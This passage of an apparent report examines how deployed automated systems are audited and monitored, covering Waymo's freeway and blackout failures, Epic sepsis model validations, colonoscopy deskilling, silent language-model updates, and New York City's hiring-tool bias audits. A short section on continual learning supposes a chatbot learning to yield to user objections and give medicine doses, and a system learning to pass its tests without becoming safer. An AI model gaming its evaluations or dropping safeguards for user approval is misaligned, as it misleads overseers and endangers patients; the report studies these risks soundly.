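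The power cut also exposed a weakness in the usual fallback, which is to stop. Stopping is reasonable for one car that can't determine how to proceed on a quiet street, but dozens of cars stopped at junctions can block traffic across an entire district. A safety case that counts stopping as a safe outcome needs to specify where cars may stop, for how long, and how many may stop at once.

California's DMV and its Public Utilities Commission said they were looking into the incident. Waymos were involved in traffic jams again during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor asked the state for standards covering emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)). According to GSMinfo, the city now uses digital boundaries to keep the cars away from large events. This removes a predictable problem from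 the domain, but the cars would still be operating there during an unexpected blackout.

### Adding freeways

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Before the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo software engineering director, described some of the new risks, saying that collisions at freeway speeds are more severe and that construction and police activity can be different there (Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

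Waymo's cars later made mistakes in those two situations. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The company stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. It also changed its operations to help staff identify planned closures. Freeway driving resumed from June 25.

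On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). On November 11, the DMV barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended its freeway service in other states too. The company said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

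Waymo therefore knew that its freeway domain included construction zones, and after May it also knew that its cars could fail in them. It had fixed the software and judged it ready, but the November incidents show that whatever tests it used did not cover enough of the ways a crew can close a road. Even many simulated zones would leave this gap if they all resembled the Phoenix and Bay Area closures that prompted the recall.

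The 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about freeway construction. Waymo excluded freeways from its comparison because it had driven too few miles on them. In terms of the earlier calculation about changes in the input mix, freeway construction had a share of zero in the old record, so that record puts no limit on the failure rate there.

### New cities and snow

City streets elsewhere are a more favourable case, because much of what the cars meet will be familiar. The first two columns below come from Waymo's published data, and the last two follow from its rates:

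| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo / human | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 2 | 0 |

Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, which is some evidence that its performance carries over from one city to another. But Waymo chose these cities and prepared for each one, and none of them has much snow. The average also hides local failures. Austin has one of the largest reductions in injury crashes, but its school district counted 19 illegal passes.

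A new city produces useful evidence sooner for common crashes than for rare ones. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had about seven injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 55 over the same distance, so the difference is already clear. Waymo also reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes there, but human drivers would have had only about two. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. The cars would need to drive a total of about 13.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that their serious-crash rate is below the human one.

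Insurers have to set a price before that evidence exists. One established method is credibility weighting, in which an actuary takes an average of the old rate and the new one and gives the new one more weight as miles accumulate. Suppose a new city has five injury crashes in its first four million miles, or 1.25 per million, compared with 0.67 in the existing record. If the actuary gives the new figure a weight of 30%, the estimate is:

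0.30 × 1.25 + 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.84

Giving the old record a weight of 70% assumes that the two places are alike. That may be reasonable for another warm city with a similar street plan, but it would be a guess for a city with icy roads, because cars take longer to stop on ice, and snow can hide lane markings. Neither Waymo's record nor its human benchmark includes appreciable driving in snow.

Before a launch, a company therefore has to rely on other evidence. Waymo tests on public roads with trained specialists at the wheel and runs simulations. In one study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put the simulated Waymo in place of each human driver. It avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results help assess dangers found in recorded crashes, but they can't include a crash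 that only a driverless car would cause, such as one that follows from a remote assistant's wrong answer.

### What regulators can require

California's DMV adopted rules on April 28, 2026, that let it restrict part of a driverless service and let police cite companies for traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The DMV's November order applied such a restriction, barring Waymo's cars from freeways but not from city streets, where the company has a long record. Before the cars can return to freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, which resembles one branch of a safety case requested after the failure.

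After the power cut, Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should require proof in advance that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal rules on remote assistance, including backup staff for a catastrophic failure. Waymo says an independent auditor has already found that its remote assistance conforms to industry best practices. That finding doesn't include the two numbers an auditor would need to assess the school bus and blackout cases: how often the assistants answer wrongly, and how long a car waits when hundreds of others are requesting help.

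## Studies of systems after the site, the users or the software changed

People are less likely to notice when a hospital program misses a sick patient than when a driverless car enters a closed lane, because doctors may assume that the patient simply got worse. To find out how such a program performs at a new hospital, or years after its launch, researchers have to search the records to work out which patients it should have flagged. Several teams have done this for software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail.

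### The Epic sepsis model at other hospitals

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The software recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a level the hospital chose. Epic had developed and checked it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

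Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of only 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was right. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors hadn't given antibiotics promptly, the patients an alert could have helped most.

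The change of hospital explains only part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. The model's first version also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

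The effect of a change of site is easier to see when hospitals all use the same definition of sepsis. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained separate results for nine hospitals in one network, with about 807,000 admissions in total. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common and highest at the two where it was least common. A higher rate of sepsis doesn't lower an AUROC by itself, so the likelier explanation is that the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs treated more complicated patients, in whom early sepsis is harder to recognise.

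### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and a hospital can retrain it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems just after each had switched. All four had retrained the model locally. To compare them, the team found the score at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis at each site:

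| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

This time the developer's figures were about right on average. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, and the results at the four sites fell both above and below that range. The new version also did better than the old one at every site. But the old version, which the team scored in the background, reached 0.84 at one of the other three sites, higher than the new version's 0.82 at Michigan. A hospital's location and patients can therefore matter as much as the version it runs.

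The alert level doesn't carry over either. If Michigan had used Emory's level of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's level of 14. A hospital needs its own test to choose a level, even if it trusts the model.

The last column affects the result more than it seems to. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the team excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model can't give a useful warning for them, so a level that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total. The software's usefulness therefore depends partly on how quickly a hospital's laboratory returns blood counts.

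A good AUROC may reflect many patients who are easy to classify. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts without showing anyone its scores. The AUROC was 0.89 across 198,494 encounters, but 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and few of those had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart.

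Results also depend on how researchers count scores. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at three Boston-area hospitals without retraining it. They obtained an AUROC of 0.86 using one score per stay, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. Staff can't choose scores this way because they don't know when sepsis will begin. When the team instead checked each hour's scores against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

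Hospitals often silence repeated alerts to spare staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alert often silenced a later one that would have come just before sepsis began. The software was the same with and without silencing, so an auditor who tested it without the hospital's silencing rule would have overestimated its value.

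### Alerts during the pandemic

A system can also meet new conditions without moving anywhere. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses had reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts from the first version at Michigan and three other health systems. They allowed at most one alert per patient per day and compared the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after:

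| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | |

Part of the increase in the percentage came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have come to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have another cause, and sicker patients are a plausible one.

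The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show that the model had become worse. Alerts can also increase because more patients have sepsis. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 6% of the others. If 6% of patients have sepsis, it flags 9% of all patients, and about two in five flags are right. If 28% have sepsis, far more than a real hospital would expect, it flags 21%, and four in five flags are right. The alerts have more than doubled, as they did in 2020, but the model's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

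The reverse can also happen. Suppose that, in the hospital where 6% of patients have sepsis, better hygiene halves the number of cases, but a new virus replaces those cases with patients who have the same temperatures, pulse rates and blood results. The model receives the same data and flags the same number of people, but only one flag in five is now correct. Someone monitoring only the inputs and alerts would see no change.

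Correcting for the new mix of inputs wouldn't help with this kind of failure, which was also a real possibility in 2020. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts mainly around bacterial infections, so even an accurate alert might have prompted the wrong treatment for a patient with COVID-19.

Models don't necessarily get worse over time. Dutta and colleagues kept the software unchanged and found no decline in the second version's weekly performance. But their study ran only from mid-March to the end of August, so it didn't cover a winter, when flu and other respiratory infections bring in a different group of patients.

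### Doctors who had become used to AI

Using a system can change the people who use it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues raised this concern about colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and software can mark possible growths on the screen. The researchers wanted to know how well doctors performed without the software once they were used to having it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports the adenoma detection rate of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that may turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop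 is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that, once the centres had the software, the examinations that used it were chosen at random. The random selection matters because doctors who could choose might have kept the AI for difficult patients, which would have made the other examinations look different.

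But the study did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the software arrived. The second group may have had fewer adenomas to find, or something else at the centres may have changed during the winter. A comparison group of centres that never introduced AI would have helped, since a seasonal drop should have appeared there too. Each doctor also did only about 34 unassisted examinations after the change, so it is hard to tell whether most doctors got slightly worse or a few got much worse.

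Three months is also too short to show what kind of change this was. Doctors may have lost some skill, which could require retraining, or they may have paid less attention because the software usually helped, which might pass after a few weeks without AI. The study is a reason to measure how doctors perform without AI, but it isn't strong evidence that AI generally makes them worse.

A trial planned in advance can address some of these objections. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* describes one in Norway that looked for both gains and losses in skill among doctors with different amounts of experience. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, which the national quality register already collected.

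An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that patients could still be better off overall if AI-assisted examinations find more than doctors used to find alone. The expert added that it could be a problem if doctors put less effort into their own decisions while they are supposed to oversee the AI. An audit that tests doctor and software together at launch would not reveal a loss of skill, because the software might compensate for it. The loss would show when the software failed or couldn't recognise a growth. A hospital could check for it by having doctors do some examinations without AI every few months, as the Polish centres did, although patients might reasonably object to getting the examination that finds less.

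### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A hospital that runs Epic's software knows when it changes version, but the clinic with the appointment chatbot may not know when the language model behind it changes. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, examines whether an outsider could find out. It reviews the public documents of seven companies that develop models and six that host them for customers.

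A safety evaluation can be fully linked to the system in use only if the evaluation identifies the exact version tested, the service identifies the version that is answering, and the company explains which changes lead to a new evaluation or limit what the old one supports. None of the 13 provided all three in its public documentation.

The paper also reports four small experiments on behaviour:

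- **Type of response:** the researchers looked at replies that steer a user away from danger without refusing. A test that counts only refusals could mark such a reply as a failure.
- **Place of service:** they compared DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, at different endpoints, the connection points through which customers reach a model.
- **Language:** they compared behaviour in different languages within a single service.
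- **Time:** they repeated tests for 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness.

Behaviour varied in all four respects, but the researchers couldn't trace the differences to a specific cause. Only the last experiment directly concerns change over time. The second would matter to a supplier that moved the chatbot to a cheaper host, because a model with the same name might behave differently there. The third is about a weakness that could exist from the first day of deployment.

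Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, explain why a version name may not be enough to identify the model in use. They scored nine model providers on how well they disclose changes, and the average was 44% of the available points. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek, for example, has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times.

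Choosing a dated version would protect the clinic from that kind of replacement, but not necessarily from changes around the model. A provider can alter a safety filter, add instructions or send some requests to a different model, and any of these may change the chatbot's replies while the name stays the same. Removing randomness doesn't help either, because identical settings don't guarantee that the system is the same.

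These reviews cover only what companies disclose, so they can't show how often companies secretly change their models. A provider with poor documentation might never alter a model after release. One person did the scoring for Abraham and Bucknall's review, though a co-author then checked the scores against the evidence. The two reviews also use similar criteria, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two quite different methods would have been. They do establish that a clinic can't confirm from public information that an old safety evaluation still describes the model it uses.

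Outsiders could test the systems instead, but six of the nine providers had terms that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect testing in the public interest. They also propose that providers disclose a change when it adds dangerous capabilities, alters behaviour by more than a set amount or replaces an important component. Some laws set their own conditions for requiring a new assessment.

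### How a clinic could detect an update

The clinic can test the chatbot itself, without access to the model. *RADE* (2026) describes a simple measure for this. The clinic keeps a fixed set of requests and records what the chatbot does with each, such as answering, refusing or passing the patient to staff. After an update it sends the same requests again and counts the share for which the outcome differs:

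D = number of changed outcomes ÷ number of requests

Suppose the set has 1,000 requests, and an update corrects 30 outcomes and spoils 30 others. The overall score stays the same, but 60 outcomes have changed, so D is 6% and staff know which requests to look at. A fairly small set can reveal that outcomes have changed. If an update changes the outcome for 1% of requests, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected request.

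Language models can reply differently to the same request, so the clinic should first run the set twice on the same version. If 2% of outcomes differ between those two runs, a D of 2% after an update is little evidence that the update changed the chatbot's behaviour. D also measures only changes in the type of outcome. If the chatbot used to give the correct opening hours and now gives the wrong ones, D is zero because it answered both times. *RADE* therefore recommends also checking whether the answers are correct and adding new requests unlike those in the old set.

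The order of the tests also matters. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which studies fairness audits of language models that companies serve online, acknowledges that in one of its experiments each type of test text always came at the same point in the run. The researchers couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the texts or from a change in the model partway through. A clinic that tested all its English requests in the morning and all its Polish ones in the afternoon would have the same problem, which it could avoid by mixing them.

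### Systems that learn while people use them

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers systems that would change continuously, unlike the separate updates discussed so far. Today's large language models learn nothing permanent from a conversation. Developers train a model, stop the training, evaluate the result and release it. Under continual learning, the model's internal numbers would keep changing as people used it, so the version in use would soon differ from the one that passed the evaluation.

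When a chatbot remembers a patient's name or looks up a document, that information is stored outside the model's parameters, and somebody can delete it if it is harmful. But if a model learns something harmful by changing its parameters, nobody yet has a reliable way to remove just that lesson.

The essay's most convincing example is about refusals. Some users who object to a refusal have a good reason for their request, but a model that learns from user satisfaction may gradually learn to give in to any objection. The clinic's chatbot could go wrong this way without any attack. Patients who ask about medicine doses will be happier with an answer than with a telephone number, so training the chatbot on their ratings could teach it to give doses.

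One proposed remedy is a drift bound, a limit on how far the system may move from its evaluated state before it needs a new evaluation. The clinic could use the measure D to set one for the chatbot, but it would have to compare each version with the one that passed the audit. If it compared each version only with the previous one, 50 updates that each changed 0.5% of outcomes would all look harmless, but together they could change up to 25%. According to the essay, a system might also learn from the tests themselves and get better at passing them without becoming safer.

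Other proposals include logging what a system has learned and separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe. None of these is ready for use. The essay reports no experiments, and its author thinks continual learning at scale is still far off for the most advanced models. A narrow product also has less need for continual learning. The chatbot can look up new opening hours in a database without changing the model that the auditor tested.

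### What monitoring can and can't detect

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reviews monitoring methods for NIST. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, which about 200 outside experts attended along with officials from more than ten federal agencies. People in the field agreed that monitoring after release is necessary, but validated methods and even shared terms are at an early stage. The report describes these difficulties but doesn't test solutions.

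It divides monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service keeps running, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it follows the rules, and what wider effects it has. A company can do one of these well and neglect the others, for example by checking that the chatbot's servers are running but not whether it sends patients to the right doctor.

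To learn whether a system still works, a hospital or clinic has four main sources of information:

| What to track | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages or the languages they write in | New kinds of patient or request, almost at once | A changed right answer for familiar inputs |
| Outputs, such as alerts per day | Sudden changes in behaviour | Whether the new outputs are correct |
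| Overrides, when staff reject an output | Mistakes that staff notice | Mistakes that staff accept, and patients whom the system never flagged |
| Later outcomes, such as confirmed diagnoses | Actual accuracy | Recent failures, and cases that nobody ever diagnosed |

Overrides are especially easy to misread. If nurses dismiss more sepsis alerts than last year, the model may have become worse, or the nurses may be tired of alerts and dismissing good ones. If they dismiss fewer, the model may have improved, or the nurses may have stopped checking its alerts. Reading a sample of dismissed and accepted cases can show which explanation is right, but it takes time from people who know the right answer.

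Outcomes are the best evidence, but small hospitals collect them slowly. If a sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 60% to 50%, a hospital needs about 190 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test. At the rates Dutta and colleagues recorded, each of the two academic hospitals they studied would have that many in under three weeks. The two smallest hospitals had 102 cases between them in five and a half months, so each would need about 21 months. Small hospitals could combine their results with those of larger hospitals, but the larger hospitals' cases might then hide a fault that occurred only at the small ones.

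Even whether a patient counts as a confirmed case depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients and the same scores. One gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94, another gave 3,881 and 0.85, and the third, which they had used to train the model, gave 5,832 and 0.89. These AUROCs vary almost as much as those of the four health systems in the table above. A hospital that changed its definition could therefore report a large gain or loss in accuracy even if the software and the patients stayed the same.

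The software can also affect the outcomes used to judge it. In the four-system study, patients counted as having sepsis only if doctors ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them, which can make the patient a confirmed case and the alert appear correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but they found that sepsis rates hadn't changed after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. A successful alert can also be wrongly counted as false if it leads to treatment that prevents organ failure, because the patient then never meets the definition.

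Dutta and colleagues avoided both problems by hiding the scores from staff, but a silent test can't show how doctors respond to alerts. It's also hard to repeat once a hospital relies on the software. The health systems in the four-system study needed their alerts for patient care, so they couldn't turn them off to test both versions silently.

Missed cases remain the hardest to count. The definition in the four-system study leaves out patients whose sepsis went untreated, so the study doesn't count them as misses when a model fails to flag them. Experts could review a random sample of patients who had no alert. But at most of these hospitals, only 1% to 3% of such patients had sepsis by the official count, so a hospital would have to review at least a thousand records to learn much about the missed cases.

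Some of the chatbot's outcomes are known quickly. If it books the wrong doctor, the patient will probably complain, and the calendar will show the booking. But if it tells the man with chest pain to rest and he has a heart attack that evening, he will go to a hospital, where the staff have no reason to ask whether he wrote to a chatbot first.

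## Audits in practice: hiring tools, welfare screening and the rules on changed use

A rejected job applicant is in a similar position to those hospital staff. Software may have ranked her below other candidates, but she can't see their scores and may not know that the employer used it. New York City tried to address this with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. Employers that rely on certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

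### One ratio and what it leaves out

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool lets through. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool passes 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, the rates are 50% and 30%, and the ratio for Black applicants is:

0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that employers don't have to act on a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

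The ratio is the kind of clear target that Wang and colleagues associate with task-specific systems, but auditors calculated it in different ways. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits from 44 reports published by early November 2024. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate. The auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison.

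A correct ratio also leaves out much of what an employer or applicant would want to know. It doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1 with enough applicants. The law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a video interview tool could give low scores to people with a speech impairment and still have perfect ratios.

For tools that score candidates, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, but employers often set a different cut-off. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, a ratio of women to men of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43.

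The published result may not describe the employer's own hiring. DCWP lets several employers pool their records, even if they hire for different jobs, provided that each employer relying on the result contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. For example, a tool might select 50% of 2,000 men and 47% of 2,000 women in the pooled records, a ratio of 0.94. If one employer contributed 100 men and 100 women, of whom the tool selected 50 men and 25 women, its own ratio would be 0.50, but the published result would not show this.

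In 83% of the audits, the auditor also didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and DCWP doesn't allow auditors to infer it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could change each ratio. Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 50% of the most selected group, which gives a ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.27.

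In audits that reported the number of missing applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, because the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. But when the team assumed they were split among the groups in the same way as the known applicants, 28% could still have been below 0.8.

If an employer has too few records, its auditor can use test data, and DCWP does not specify what that data should contain. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, so their ratios had no connection with how the tool treats people.

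### Why few employers posted an audit

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results, the team counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers using the same software can have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and of the 26 that answered the team's questions, 23 said it didn't apply to them. An employer with no posted audit might have no such tool, might consider itself exempt,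 or might have an audit it prefers not to publish. The team calls this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell which explanation applies.

Employers have a reason to withhold an unfavourable audit. The city can fine an employer at most $1,500 a day for one continuing violation, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost more, and the audit might be used as evidence. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though Wright and colleagues couldn't establish why. The incentive may have grown since December 2025, when New York State amended its human rights law to recognise expressly that a practice can be illegal because of its discriminatory effect, even without intent (National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments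 on AI Use*).

Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios, of which only nine (2.3%) were below 0.8. Selective publication might explain this, but the low percentage isn't proof of it. Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two results are closer than they look, because the 2.3% is a share of ratios and the 53% is a share of audits. If 2.3% of ratios were low and scattered at random, an audit with 20 ratios would have about a 38% chance of including at least one low ratio.

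The auditors also have limited access and some reason to please their clients. DCWP doesn't count auditors as independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, helped to develop the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. But the employer or vendor still chooses the auditor, without city approval. One auditor declared that tools "passed" in audits where most applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

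Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave auditors to settle how they get access to the algorithm and what evidence they collect. Most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the vendor's software or training data. Without that access, an auditor can still calculate a ratio from a spreadsheet of past decisions, but may not be able to explain a low ratio or tell whether the vendor has changed the tool. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 with a report from 2024. Without version numbers, it was hard to tell whether a ratio had changed between the two years because of the software, the applicants or chance.

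### What the state found when it checked the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement of the law ineffective. The city had found one problem when it reviewed audits from 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

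The city chose those 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits, so even a thorough review would have missed much of the problem, namely the employers that had published none.

For those employers, the city depended on complaints, and few came. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, and 75% never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection, so the firm would gain from stricter enforcement. They say the city agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were rare or to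 set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

The agency may be better equipped now. In September 2026 it announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). More staff could improve enforcement, but they wouldn't fix a ratio that omits disability. Even if complete data on race and disability improved the measurement, employers might still not publish it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public register, which would prevent them from quietly replacing an old report. The register would still be incomplete as long as employers decided for themselves whether the law applied to them.

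Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, and has required them to notify employees that they use it. The state hasn't required a bias audit (National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026)). New York City does require one, but sets no limit on the measured bias.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

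Amsterdam had fewer of New York's problems with access and incentives, because the city was developing its own model and wanted to know whether it was fair. The model, Smart Check, was meant to flag welfare applications that needed investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias. It had consulted experts, run bias tests and asked for feedback from people the system would affect, according to a journalistic account published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

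The model used 15 pieces of information, none of which directly stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background, and flagged anyone whose risk score was above 0.56. A flag didn't mean rejection, but an investigator could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

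| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

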